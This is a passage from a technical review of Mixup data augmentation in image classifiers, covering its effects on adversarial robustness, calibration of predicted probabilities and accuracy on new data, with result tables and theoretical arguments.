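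Lamb and colleagues report that error on unattacked CIFAR-10 images was 4.43% with standard training, 12.32% with adversarial training and 6.45% with the combination. They found the combination as robust as adversarial training alone, even against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. They also checked for gradient masking by running black-box attacks and confirming that PGD was always stronger than FGSM.

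They suggest that ordinary accuracy improves because blending makes the training data more varied, which adversarial training seems to need, and because Manifold Mixup compresses the features. To test compression, they froze each trained network and trained a small second network to predict random labels from the frozen features. Random labels should be harder to fit when the features keep less information about individual images. Accuracy on 10,000 random labels was 92% with standard training, 97% with adversarial training and 71% with the combination based on Manifold Mixup.

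In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) independently re-tested the combination using their own implementation and attacks at $8/255$, and found that it reduced robustness. They repeated the 10-step and 100-step attacks from five random starting points, and the 1,000-step attack from two. The transfer attack computes its examples on a separately trained copy of the network.

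| Network and training | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 83.2 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 59.8 |
| ResNet-18, with Mixup | 89.5 | 42.6 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 59.5 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 86.9 | 46.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 62.8 |
| Wide ResNet, with Mixup | 92.6 | 45.0 | 36.6 | 36.4 | 63.6 |

Under a ten-step attack, adding Mixup seems to lower robust accuracy by only one or two points. Under a 1,000-step attack, the drop is 3.9 points for the smaller network and 8.4 for the larger one. Transfer attacks succeeding more often than white-box attacks would be a sign of gradient masking, but the reverse holds throughout. The short attack understated the drop because it was less effective on the networks trained with Mixup.

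The table doesn't fully isolate Mixup's effect, because half of the combination's loss comes from unattacked images, while the adversarial training in Balaji and colleagues' formula uses only attacked ones. This difference could account for some of the higher ordinary accuracy and lower robustness. Adversarial training with a smaller budget also raises ordinary accuracy and lowers robustness, so a fair comparison would test whether adding Mixup gives a better trade-off than reducing the budget.

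Mixing adversarial examples also weakens their perturbations. If two images have perturbations $\delta$ and $\delta'$, their blend has the perturbation $\lambda\delta+(1-\lambda)\delta'$. Suppose that every entry of both is $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, with independent signs. An entry of the blended perturbation then has size $\epsilon$ where the signs agree and $\lvert2\lambda-1\rvert\,\epsilon$ where they differ. The second size averages $\epsilon/2$ at $\alpha=1$, so the average size of an entry is $0.75\,\epsilon$. The blended perturbation is also not the worst one for the blended image, because the attacker designed each part for a different image.

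Adversarially optimised mixup avoids this by attacking the blend itself:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x+\delta),\tilde y\big)\Big].$$

This trains the network in every direction around the segments, which fills part of the gap that Mixup leaves. But it needs a multi-step attack on every blend, so it loses Mixup's advantage of adding almost no computation to training.

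CutMix has proved more useful than Mixup in adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues found in 2021 that data augmentation improved robust accuracy substantially when they averaged the network's weights over many training steps. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks and then declines. Augmentation delays the decline, which leaves more good sets of weights to average. Methods that combine regions of images, such as CutMix, helped most, and the approach reached about 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ without extra images.

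One likely reason for the difference is that Mixup reduces contrast, while CutMix leaves every pixel at full contrast. In an equal Mixup blend, each object has half its original contrast but the maximum perturbation stays at $8/255$, so the attack is twice as large relative to the object's contrast.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack, offers a more reliable comparison than FGSM or a few steps of PGD. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of $8/255$, using adversarial training with large networks and a great many generated images. Pang and colleagues' Mixup network fell to 3% under PGD at the same budget, and its accuracy would probably be even lower under AutoAttack.

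### Mixing at test time

Mixup Inference leaves training unchanged and blends each test image $x$ with other images before classifying it. Pang and colleagues fix a share $\lambda$, draw a clean image $x_s$ from the training distribution, and run the network on $\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x_s$. They repeat this with 30 different images $x_s$ and average the predictions. The version that works best as a stand-alone defence draws $x_s$ from classes other than the one the network first predicted for $x$.

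If the input contains a perturbation $\delta$, only $\lambda\delta$ remains in each blend. With $\lambda=0.6$, a maximum perturbation of $8/255$ shrinks to $4.8/255$. Each blend is also a different image, so a perturbation designed for the original may not work on it.

Blending shrinks the evidence for the correct class along with the perturbation, so shrinking the perturbation isn't enough by itself to improve robustness. For a linear score $w\cdot x$ and partners with mean zero, the blended score is on average $\lambda\,w\cdot x+\lambda\,w\cdot\delta$. The perturbation's effect is as large relative to the image's as before, so every decision and every adversarial example stays the same. Any benefit must therefore come from the network's non-linear behaviour, and in particular from perturbations that no longer work on the blended images.

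Pang and colleagues first tested the method against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The attacker computes adversarial examples for the ordinary network, and the defender then classifies them with Mixup Inference. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at $8/255$.

| Training and test-time method | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 93.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
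| Mixup, Gaussian noise | 84.4 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Mixup, Mixup Inference | 83.9 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Standard, Mixup Inference | 81.6 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Interpolated Adversarial Training | 89.7 | 46.7 | 42.5 |
| Interpolated Adversarial Training, Gaussian noise | 84.7 | 55.6 | 53.5 |
| Interpolated Adversarial Training, Mixup Inference | 84.2 | 64.5 | 63.3 |

Mixup Inference works much better on a network trained with Mixup than on one trained in the standard way, which supports the claim that the method exploits linear behaviour between examples. It also lowers accuracy on unattacked images, by 10 points for the Mixup network and 5.5 for the adversarially trained one.

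The rows with Gaussian noise are a reason for caution about the size of the gain. Adding noise at test time raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 11 points under the 200-step attack, with no change to the network. Part of the improvement from either method may come from disrupting adversarial perturbations that weren't designed to withstand it.

Pang and colleagues tested Mixup Inference against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the method and can prepare for it. At each PGD step, the attacker draws many clean partners, computes a perturbation for each blend, and averages the perturbations, which favours those that work across many blends. They report that accuracy fell as the attacker used more partners, but that the network still did better with Mixup Inference than without it.

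That result depends on how well the adaptive attack was designed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* attacks thirteen published defences again, including Mixup Inference, and concludes that attacks tailored to each defence can circumvent all of them. When a defence is built on an adversarially trained network, circumventing it removes the protection the defence added, but some robustness from training can remain.

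## Calibration of the predicted probabilities

Mixup usually makes a network less confident. This improves the calibration of an overconfident network but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident. Some published results therefore show better calibration and others worse, depending mostly on how strong the mixing is and whether the researchers adjusted the confidence after training.

### Why mixed labels lower confidence

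In standard training, every label puts all its probability on one class, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more certain. With mixup, near-certainty raises the loss on most blends of two classes. At $\alpha=1$, only one blend in fifty gives a single image more than 99% of the weight, compared with about two in five at $\alpha=0.2$.

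The loss doesn't require lower confidence on unmixed photographs, and the Mixup-optimal classifier usually gives training examples a probability of 1. But a network whose output changes gradually can't have reduced confidence on a blend that is 95% cat and full confidence on a pure cat. In the two-point logistic regression, confidence at the training points stopped at 97%.

Carratino and colleagues prove a related result for linear models trained on shrunken labels. It sets a lower bound on the average entropy of the predictions, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is 0 for complete certainty and 2.30 for equal probabilities over ten classes. With ten equally common classes and the label shrinkage of $\alpha=1$, the average entropy on the training set is at least 0.58, a quarter of the maximum, even if a model trained on the original labels would be completely certain. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024)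 attributes the better calibration of Mixup networks on CIFAR-10 to the geometry of their last-layer features, which makes confidence on a blend vary with $\lambda$.

Lowering confidence can improve or worsen calibration. Suppose two binary classifiers are 98% confident in every prediction, but one is right 86% of the time and the other 98%. If Mixup pulls their confidence a quarter of the way towards 50%, as it does the average label at $\alpha=1$, both become 86% confident. This matches the first classifier's accuracy but makes the second underconfident.

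| Classifier | Share correct | Calibration error at 98% confidence | Calibration error at 86% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 86% | 12% | 0% |
| Well calibrated | 98% | 0% | 12% |

Temperature scaling can make the same correction without Mixup, using the temperature $T$ that gives the best calibration on held-out images. Here, dividing the logits by $T=2.1$ lowers the confidence from 98% to 86% and reduces the slope of the logits without changing any decision. If Mixup has made the second classifier underconfident, $T=0.47$ restores its calibration and makes its logits 2.1 times as steep. Better calibration can therefore come with either a larger or a smaller Lipschitz constant.

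### The first measurements

*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) compared Mixup with standard training on several image datasets, including ImageNet, and three text datasets. It also tested label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of each label's probability from the correct class to the others without mixing images. The table gives expected calibration errors for ResNet-18 networks.

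| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, $\alpha=0.4$ (CIFAR-10) or $0.5$ (CIFAR-100) | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, $\alpha=1$ | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, share 0.1 | 8.9% | 6.6% |

Mild mixing reduced the calibration error a little, and strong mixing raised it well above that of standard training. The improvement on CIFAR-100 may be even smaller than it looks, because another table in the same paper gives an error of 4.7% for what appears to be the same Mixup network, with identical accuracy. Across the paper's experiments, calibration was best with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4.

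Thulasidasan and colleagues also defined an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error kept falling as $\alpha$ rose, even after the ordinary calibration error began to rise. One would expect this if strong mixing makes the networks underconfident.

One experiment tested whether the labels matter by blending images as usual but giving each blend the full label of the image with the larger share. This didn't produce the calibration benefit of ordinary Mixup, so the researchers concluded that the softened labels play a significant part. The comparison is slightly unfair to mixing inputs alone, because it trains the network to be certain that a blend of 55% cat and 45% dog is a cat. This teaches overconfidence as well as removing the softened labels.

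Another of their experiments suggests that Mixup does more than rescale confidence. They trained VGG-16 networks on STL-10, which has ten classes, and then tested them on ImageNet photographs from other classes and on images of pure noise. The table gives the chance that a network is more confident on a random STL-10 image than on a random unfamiliar one, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Method | Against unfamiliar photographs | Against noise |
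|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| Standard training, temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Mixup, $\alpha=0.4$ | 83.3% | 95.9% |

Changing the temperature can alter which of two images gets more confidence when there are ten classes, but not when there are two. Even with ten, a fall almost to guessing is surprisingly large. When test images were moved away from the data in random directions, the Mixup network's accuracy fell more slowly than the standard network's, so Mixup had changed the network's behaviour away from the training images. But an attacker doesn't choose directions at random, and these tests don't bound the slope in the worst direction.

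These experiments used networks that were overconfident to begin with. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) notes that newer architectures can be better calibrated than the previous generation. Mixup would have less overconfidence to correct in such a network.

### A theory for many dimensions and few examples

The main theoretical account comes from Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, largely the same group that proved the robustness theorem. They study two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions in $p$ dimensions with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$. With noise of variance 1 in every coordinate, the classifier estimates $\theta$ from $n$ examples and computes a probability:

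$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i,\qquad P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat\theta\cdot x}}.$$

The formula would be exactly right if $\hat\theta$ equalled $\theta$. But each coordinate of the estimate has an error of variance $1/n$, so $\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2$ exceeds $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ by about $p/n$. The classifier treats this error as evidence. To be calibrated, its logits would need to be multiplied by about

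$$r=\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2+p/n}.$$

The Mixup version averages $\tilde y\tilde x$ over all pairs and mixing weights instead, which gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{mix}}=(1-t)\,\hat\theta+t\,\bar x\bar y,\qquad t=2\,\mathbb E[\lambda(1-\lambda)].$$

The last term is small, and zero if the training set is balanced between the two classes. Mixup then multiplies the logits by $1-t$, which is $2/3$ at $\alpha=1$. The table is for $\lVert\theta\rVert=1$ and an input on which the standard classifier's confidence is 95%.

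| $p/n$ | Calibrated confidence | Mixup's confidence, $\alpha=1$ | Mixup's remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 87.7% | Underconfident |
| 0.5 | 87.7% | 87.7% | None |
| 2 | 72.7% | 87.7% | Overconfident, but less than before |

Zhang and colleagues prove that Mixup can lower or raise the expected calibration error, depending on $p/n$, when $p$ and $n$ are large and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is bounded. If $p/n$ stays between two positive constants, some Beta distribution of mixing weights lowers the error with high probability, but this doesn't imply that a given $\alpha$ will help. If $p/n$ tends to zero, any fixed Beta distribution raises the error. They prove similar results for the largest calibration error at any confidence level, and for classifiers trained partly on their own guessed labels.

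Their experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 agree with this pattern. At $\alpha=1$, Mixup reduced the calibration error of wide or deep networks and could increase that of small ones.

In this model, Mixup is a form of temperature scaling. With equal classes, it doesn't move the decision boundary, and any other method that shrank $\hat\theta$ by the same factor would give the same calibration. Deep networks learn their features during training, so Mixup can also change which images they classify correctly, an effect the theorem doesn't cover.

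### What remains after temperature scaling

If confidence can be corrected after training, it is more useful to compare networks after both have been corrected. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for four ResNets, four image datasets and three values of $\alpha$. Mixup had the lower calibration error in 29 of 48 comparisons before temperature scaling, but in only 7 of 48 afterwards. Each cell of the table gives the ResNet-50 error before and after scaling, averaged over three runs.

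| Data | Standard training | Mixup, $\alpha=0.1$ | Mixup, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.67% → 0.87% | 1.89% → 1.03% | 13.7% → 1.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.99% → 0.79% | 2.22% → 1.07% | 11.5% → 0.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.5% → 2.41% | 6.63% → 1.87% | 7.44% → 2.66% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.5% → 1.23% | 7.51% → 1.28% | 7.44% → 1.65% |

On Tiny ImageNet, Mixup reduced calibration error by about 13 points, while temperature scaling alone reduced it by 19. After scaling, the differences between training methods were mostly small, except on CIFAR-100, where mild mixing at $\alpha=0.1$ still gave lower calibration errors for all four networks.

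Wang and colleagues tested parts of Mixup separately and attributed the larger calibration errors after scaling to the labels. Two variants with softened labels, one of which left the images unmixed, had much larger errors after scaling than two variants that blended images but kept one-hot labels. They argue that penalising confidence during training leaves less room for scaling to correct the probabilities later. However, the one-hot variants were always less accurate than ordinary Mixup.

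A single temperature can't correct every distortion of a network's confidence. Suppose a two-class network is right on 99% of easy images and 75% of hard ones, but training has moved its confidence to 80% and 78%, respectively. Its confidence should be much higher on the easy images and slightly lower on the hard ones, but changing the temperature moves both in the same direction.

The same example shows a weakness of expected calibration error, the usual calibration measure. A temperature of 0.7 raises the confidences to 88% and 86%. With bins ten percentage points wide, both groups fall into one bin. If the groups are equally large, average confidence and average accuracy in that bin are both 87%, so the expected calibration error is zero, even though confidence differs from accuracy by 11 points in each group.

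Binning can also give a perfectly calibrated classifier a nonzero error, because the accuracy in each bin differs from the confidence by chance and the absolute values keep these differences from cancelling. For 10,000 test images, with 9,000 in the top bin at 98% confidence and the rest spread evenly over nine bins at about 70% accuracy, the expected error of such a classifier is about 0.5%. The scaled CIFAR-10 errors in the table are between 0.8% and 1.1%, so chance could account for much of them. This makes the ranking after scaling less certain than the count of 7 out of 48 implies, but it doesn't affect the large errors before scaling.

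### Correcting the confidence or changing the blends

Carratino and colleagues' test-time correction, which shrinks the input and expands the output by $1/\bar\theta$, addresses underconfidence without using held-out images. If the classes are equally common, the correction also adds the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax. The output correction is then equivalent to a temperature of $\bar\theta$, which is 0.82 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.75 at $\alpha=1$. If the average image is zero and the logits are exactly proportional to the size of the input, the shrinking cancels the expansion. Any benefit then depends on parts of the network that break this proportionality, such as biases.

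In tests with a ResNet-34, the correction generally lowered calibration error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were more mixed.

| Test images | $\alpha$ | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted images | 0.5 | 7.9% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet-A, selected difficult photographs | 0.5 | 31.6% | 43.2% |

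The correction helped most on ordinary images after stronger mixing, when underconfidence was the likely problem. Networks tend to be overconfident on corrupted or difficult images, and raising their confidence makes that worse. $\alpha$ alone can't determine the right temperature for both kinds of image.

Wang and colleagues instead change the training so that the network can learn from one-hot labels. They blend the same two images with two different mixing weights, and then combine the outputs to estimate the output for each original image. With shares of 0.8 and 0.3 for the first image, the estimate for that image is

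$$1.4\,f(\tilde x_1)-0.4\,f(\tilde x_2),$$

which is exact if $f$ is linear along the segment. They report that this training method improved both accuracy and calibration over ordinary Mixup.

RegMixup's ordinary loss on unmixed images is another way to avoid excess entropy, meaning more uncertainty about ordinary photographs than their labels justify. A network can learn to be uncertain about strongly mixed images while the ordinary loss still trains it to be certain about clear photographs.

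The cause could also be the blends themselves. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) argues that distant pairs are more likely to produce a blend with the wrong label. It gives a lower bound on that probability which grows with the distance between the two classes. As stated, the bound can't hold in general. Suppose three classes are at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the true label at any point is that of the nearest class. A blend of 60% of the first class and 40% of the second lies at $(0.4,0)$, where the mixed label and the true label both favour the first class, but the bound gives a probability of at least 0.28 that they disagree.

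Experiments by Bouniot and colleagues give better support for the idea. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained ResNet-34 networks only on pairs closer than the median distance in each batch, or only on pairs farther apart, and found better calibration with the closer pairs. Their full method keeps every pair but adjusts the distribution of $\lambda$ to mix similar examples strongly and dissimilar ones weakly. They report that it improves both accuracy and calibration.

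The calibration gain may come from less soft labels as well as from fewer wrong ones. Close pairs are more likely to share a class, and such pairs keep one-hot labels. Mixing distant pairs only weakly also makes their labels less soft. Both changes raise confidence, so a smaller $\alpha$ in ordinary Mixup might achieve part of the same gain.

*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues against mixing pixels at all, because overlaid images and pasted fragments are too unlike real photographs for a network to learn confidence levels that carry over to real images. It proposes generating images of whole objects that combine semantic features of two classes.

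### Adding a gradient penalty

The connection between calibration and slopes has returned in recent work. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train on blended images but aim to minimise the worst average loss over all data distributions within a given distance of the training data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Finding the worst distribution exactly is hard, so they approximate the objective by adding a penalty on the gradient of the loss:

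$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\rho\left(\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\nabla\ell_i\rVert^q\right)^{1/q}.$$

Here $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $q$ depends on the chosen version of the Wasserstein distance. The table gives expected calibration errors for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain test images altered by noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
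|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.3% | 17.6% | 27.0% |
| Mixup | 14.0% | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Mixup with gradient penalty | 7.5% | 7.3% | 9.8% |

Mixup alone improved calibration on corrupted images and made it much worse on ordinary ones. The Mixup network classified 95.6% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.4 points of its 14.0% calibration error, and underconfidence must account for at least 9.6. The penalty roughly halved this calibration error but left it more than twice that of standard training. Hu and colleagues compared the networks without temperature scaling, so a suitable temperature might remove much of the difference.

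The penalty's success doesn't show that a smaller slope improved the calibration. For two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has size

$$\lvert p-\tilde y\rvert\,\lVert\nabla f(\tilde x)\rVert,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $\tilde y$ the mixed label. A close match to the label makes the penalty small even when $f$ is steep. Take an unmixed example at $x=1$ with label 1 and the score $wx$. Raising $w$ from 1.4 to 2.9 lowers the penalty from 0.28 to 0.15 and raises the confidence from 80% to 95%. In this case, the penalty corrects underconfidence by making the score steeper.

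## Accuracy on new data

Mixup usually makes a network more accurate on images it hasn't seen, but this is weak evidence that the network has become smoother. A similar gain occurs with training targets that no Lipschitz function can match exactly, and the most detailed theories explain the gain by the features a network learns, without requiring its output to change more gradually.

### The size of the gain

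Zhang and colleagues reported these test error rates in 2017, with $\alpha=1$ on CIFAR and $\alpha$ of 0.2 or 0.4 on ImageNet.

| Data | Network | Standard training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, 90 passes | ResNet-50 | 23.5% | 23.3% |
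| ImageNet, 200 passes | ResNet-50 | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 passes | ResNeXt-101 | 21.3% | 20.1% |

Mixup helped more with longer training and with larger networks. On recordings of spoken commands, Mixup with $\alpha=0.2$ lowered the error of VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised the error of the smaller LeNet from 10.3% to 11.3%. In a later experiment by Baena and colleagues, Mixup also improved the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

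Mixup improved accuracy most when some training labels were wrong. After Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, the final test error was 44.6% with standard training and 12.7% with Mixup at $\alpha=32$. But the standard network's error had been as low as 18.8% earlier in training, before it memorised the wrong labels, so stopping then would have closed most of the gap. Mixup's lowest error was 11.3%.

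Mixup and CutMix have since become common in ImageNet training recipes. In 2020, Touvron and colleagues trained the vision transformer DeiT with both, along with several other kinds of augmentation. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 78.7% without Mixup, to 80.0% without CutMix, and to 75.8% without either. New image networks trained from scratch in 2025 still often used similar recipes. The gain can be much smaller in a network that is already heavily regularised. When the PyTorch team updated its ResNet-50 recipe in 2021, Mixup added 0.1 percentage points and CutMix another 0.3. In the 2026 comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues, Mixup's gain was within the variation between runs.

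### A bound based on the slope penalty

The main argument from smoothness comes from Zhang, Deng and colleagues. A model flexible enough to fit random labels can also fit accidents of its training set, so limiting flexibility should bring the loss on new data closer to the training loss. They measure flexibility by the Rademacher complexity,

$$\mathbb E_\xi\left[\sup_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i f(x_i)\right],$$

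where each $\xi_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. It is large if, for most random choices of signs, some function in the class matches them well.

For a generalised linear model with score $w\cdot x$, they limit the class to weight vectors with a small slope penalty. In logistic regression this means

$$\mathbb E\big[p(1-p)\big]\;w^\top\Sigma w\ \le\ \gamma.$$

They prove that the complexity of this class is at most

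$$\max\left\{\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\rho}\Big)^{1/4},\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\rho}\Big)^{1/2}\right\}\sqrt{\frac{\text{rank}(\Sigma)}{n}}.$$

The constant $\rho$ comes from an assumption that keeps the factor $p(1-p)$ from becoming too small. If the inputs, labels and weights are bounded, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most a constant times this complexity, plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

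The rank of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. With $n = 50{,}000$ examples, $\sqrt{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma)/n}$ is 0.25 if the data vary in all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.045 if they vary in only 100. Zhang, Deng and colleagues contrast this with ridge regression, for which they give a bound that uses the full input dimension. But their bound for ridge regression is loose. If the data have variance 1 in $r$ directions and none in the others, a direct calculation bounds the complexity of the class $\lVert w\rVert^2\le\gamma$ by $\sqrt{\gamma r/n}$, which also depends only on the directions in which the data vary. Real photographs probably vary at least slightly in every direction, in which case the rank equals the full input dimension and gives no advantage.

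The bound doesn't require a small Lipschitz constant, because the slope penalty ignores directions in which the data don't vary. The result also compares classes of functions, not the functions that training finds. In linear regression, Mixup and standard training find the same line, so Mixup can't make the predictions more accurate, whatever the bound for the class.

For neural networks, Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove a similar bound only for two-layer ReLU networks with squared error, when Manifold Mixup blends the hidden features. This blending limits how the second layer responds to those features, but not how quickly the first layer changes them. Their proof doesn't cover deep networks trained with cross-entropy on blended images.

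### Targets that don't follow a straight line

Zhang and colleagues also varied the parts of Mixup on a PreActResNet-18, and the results fit poorly with smoothness being the main cause. Each figure is the CIFAR-10 test error at the better of two weight decay settings.

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 5.18% |
| Gaussian noise on the inputs, best of three strengths | 5.04% |
| Blended inputs, label of the nearer example | 5.17% |
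| Mixup with nearest neighbours only | 4.98% |
| Mixup with random pairs | 4.24% |

Training with Gaussian noise discourages abrupt changes in every direction around an image, which is closer to what a Lipschitz bound requires than anything Mixup does. But it improved accuracy by only 0.14 points, compared with 0.94 for Mixup, and the strongest noise raised the error above 7%. Blending nearby examples also helped less than blending random ones.

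Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, tested the linearity explanation more directly. They blended two images with a weight $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1, but blended their labels with a different weight $g$. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 without cropping, flipping or weight decay. Drawing $g$ independently of $\lambda$, or fixing the pair at $\lambda=0.7$ and $g=0.8$, worked about as well as ordinary Mixup or better.

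With independent weights, the training targets no longer change gradually between two images. If $g$ is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1, the average "cat" label is 0.75 for a blend of 51% cat and 49% dog, but 0.25 at 49% cat. The function that minimises this loss on an isolated segment jumps at the midpoint, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The trained networks were continuous, so they can't have matched the jump exactly, and Zou, Cao and colleagues didn't measure their slopes. But the accuracy gain evidently doesn't depend on training the network with labels that change linearly between images.

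### Common and rare features

Zou, Cao and colleagues propose that Mixup helps a network learn features that appear in few training examples. Suppose most cows in a training set are brown and a few are black. Flipping or rotating a picture of a brown cow doesn't produce a black one, so ordinary augmentation can't correct the imbalance.

In their mathematical model, each input consists of several patches. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class. Most examples use a common feature for this, and a small share $\rho$ use a rare one. A few patches contain faint copies of a common feature from a randomly chosen class, and the others contain Gaussian noise.

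Standard training learns the common features first. It then fits the rare examples by memorising their noise, because the network's response to that noise grows faster than its response to the rare feature. Under the scaling in the theorem, and ignoring constants, 10,000 training examples would include 10 rare ones, and the response to the noise would grow ten times as fast as the response to the rare feature. Memorised noise doesn't help on a new image, so the faint copies determine the prediction, and the network gets about half of the new rare examples wrong.

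With Mixup, the common and rare features of a class can end up in the same patch. Let $a$ be a filter's response to the common feature and $b$ its response to the rare one. The network in the model squares these responses, so the filter contributes $(\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b)^2$ to the score of the blend. The derivative with respect to $b$ is

$$2(1-\lambda)\big(\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b\big).$$

For $\lambda=0.7$, $a=1$ and $b=0.01$, this is 0.42, compared with $2b=0.02$ on an unmixed rare example. Mixup therefore strongly trains a filter that already detects brown cows to detect black ones too.

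Early in training, the push on the filters from a blend of two classes nearly cancels the push from the same pair with the mixing weights swapped, so these blends do little to move filters towards the wrong rare features. Zou, Cao and colleagues prove that Mixup brings the test error close to zero at some point during training, while the error of standard training stays at or above about $\rho/2$.

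This explanation doesn't depend on smoothness. The network's scores are quadratic in the input, so, like $x^2$, they have no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. Learning the rare feature also gives the network a steeper slope in that feature's direction than standard training does. Standard training may produce steeper slopes in the directions of the noise it memorises, and the theorem doesn't compare the two networks' largest slopes.

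### Several features in each class

A related model gives each class two features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, either of which is enough to identify the class. A network that has learned only noses fails on a photograph that shows only the tail. In *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022), Chidambaram and colleagues prove that standard training can learn only one feature per class in such a model, while Mixup with $\lambda$ fixed at 1/2 learns both.

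Suppose, for example, that one aircraft shows its nose with strength 0.3 and its tail with strength 0.7, and another shows them with strengths 0.6 and 0.4. A network that uses only the nose gives the two aircraft scores of 0.3 and 0.6. When either aircraft is blended equally with the same ship, "aircraft" and "ship" should get equal scores, but this network can't achieve that for both aircraft. If it adds the two features instead, both aircraft score 1, so it can give "aircraft" and "ship" equal scores in both blends.

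This preference for low-variance features also moved the boundary closer to the data in the four-point robustness example, so it can make a network more accurate on one data set and easier to attack on another.

More recent analyses disagree about what mixing contributes. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, study a three-layer convolutional network on data with two features per class. They prove that removing part of an image's content, as random cropping does, makes the network learn both features. In their account, Mixup instead weakens the original features and adds features from another image, which trains the network to cope with noise. CutMix combines the two effects because it covers part of one image with part of another.

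Oh and Yun (2024) also proved an advantage for CutMix. In their model, training with Cutout, which blanks out a region of each image, lets a network learn rare features that standard training misses. Training with CutMix lets it learn even rarer ones.

Noise tolerance is the mechanism in these theories closest to smoothness, but it doesn't bound the slope in the worst direction. The theorems all concern shallow networks and artificial data made of separate features. They show that Mixup can improve accuracy through these mechanisms, but we don't know how much each one contributes in a large network trained on photographs.

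### The geometry of the last layer

A third explanation concerns how the network arranges its features just before the final classification. Late in standard training, the features of each class usually converge towards a single point, and these points spread out at equal angles around their common centre, a pattern called neural collapse. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two points, measured from that centre, is $-1/9$.

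In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan examined how Mixup affects this pattern. Blends of two images from the same class aligned with that class's last-layer weight vector. Blends of different classes formed channels along the decision boundary rather than straight lines between the two class points. This fits the earlier point that a straight line in the probabilities is a curve in the logits.

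Accuracy on new data is harder to infer from this arrangement than calibration is, because the arrangement describes training images, and a network can arrange those neatly without learning anything useful. Zhu and colleagues found in 2021 that sufficiently large networks show neural collapse even when the training labels are random. The arrangement also doesn't limit how sharply the earlier layers' outputs can change with the input.

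### Choosing pairs changes the training data

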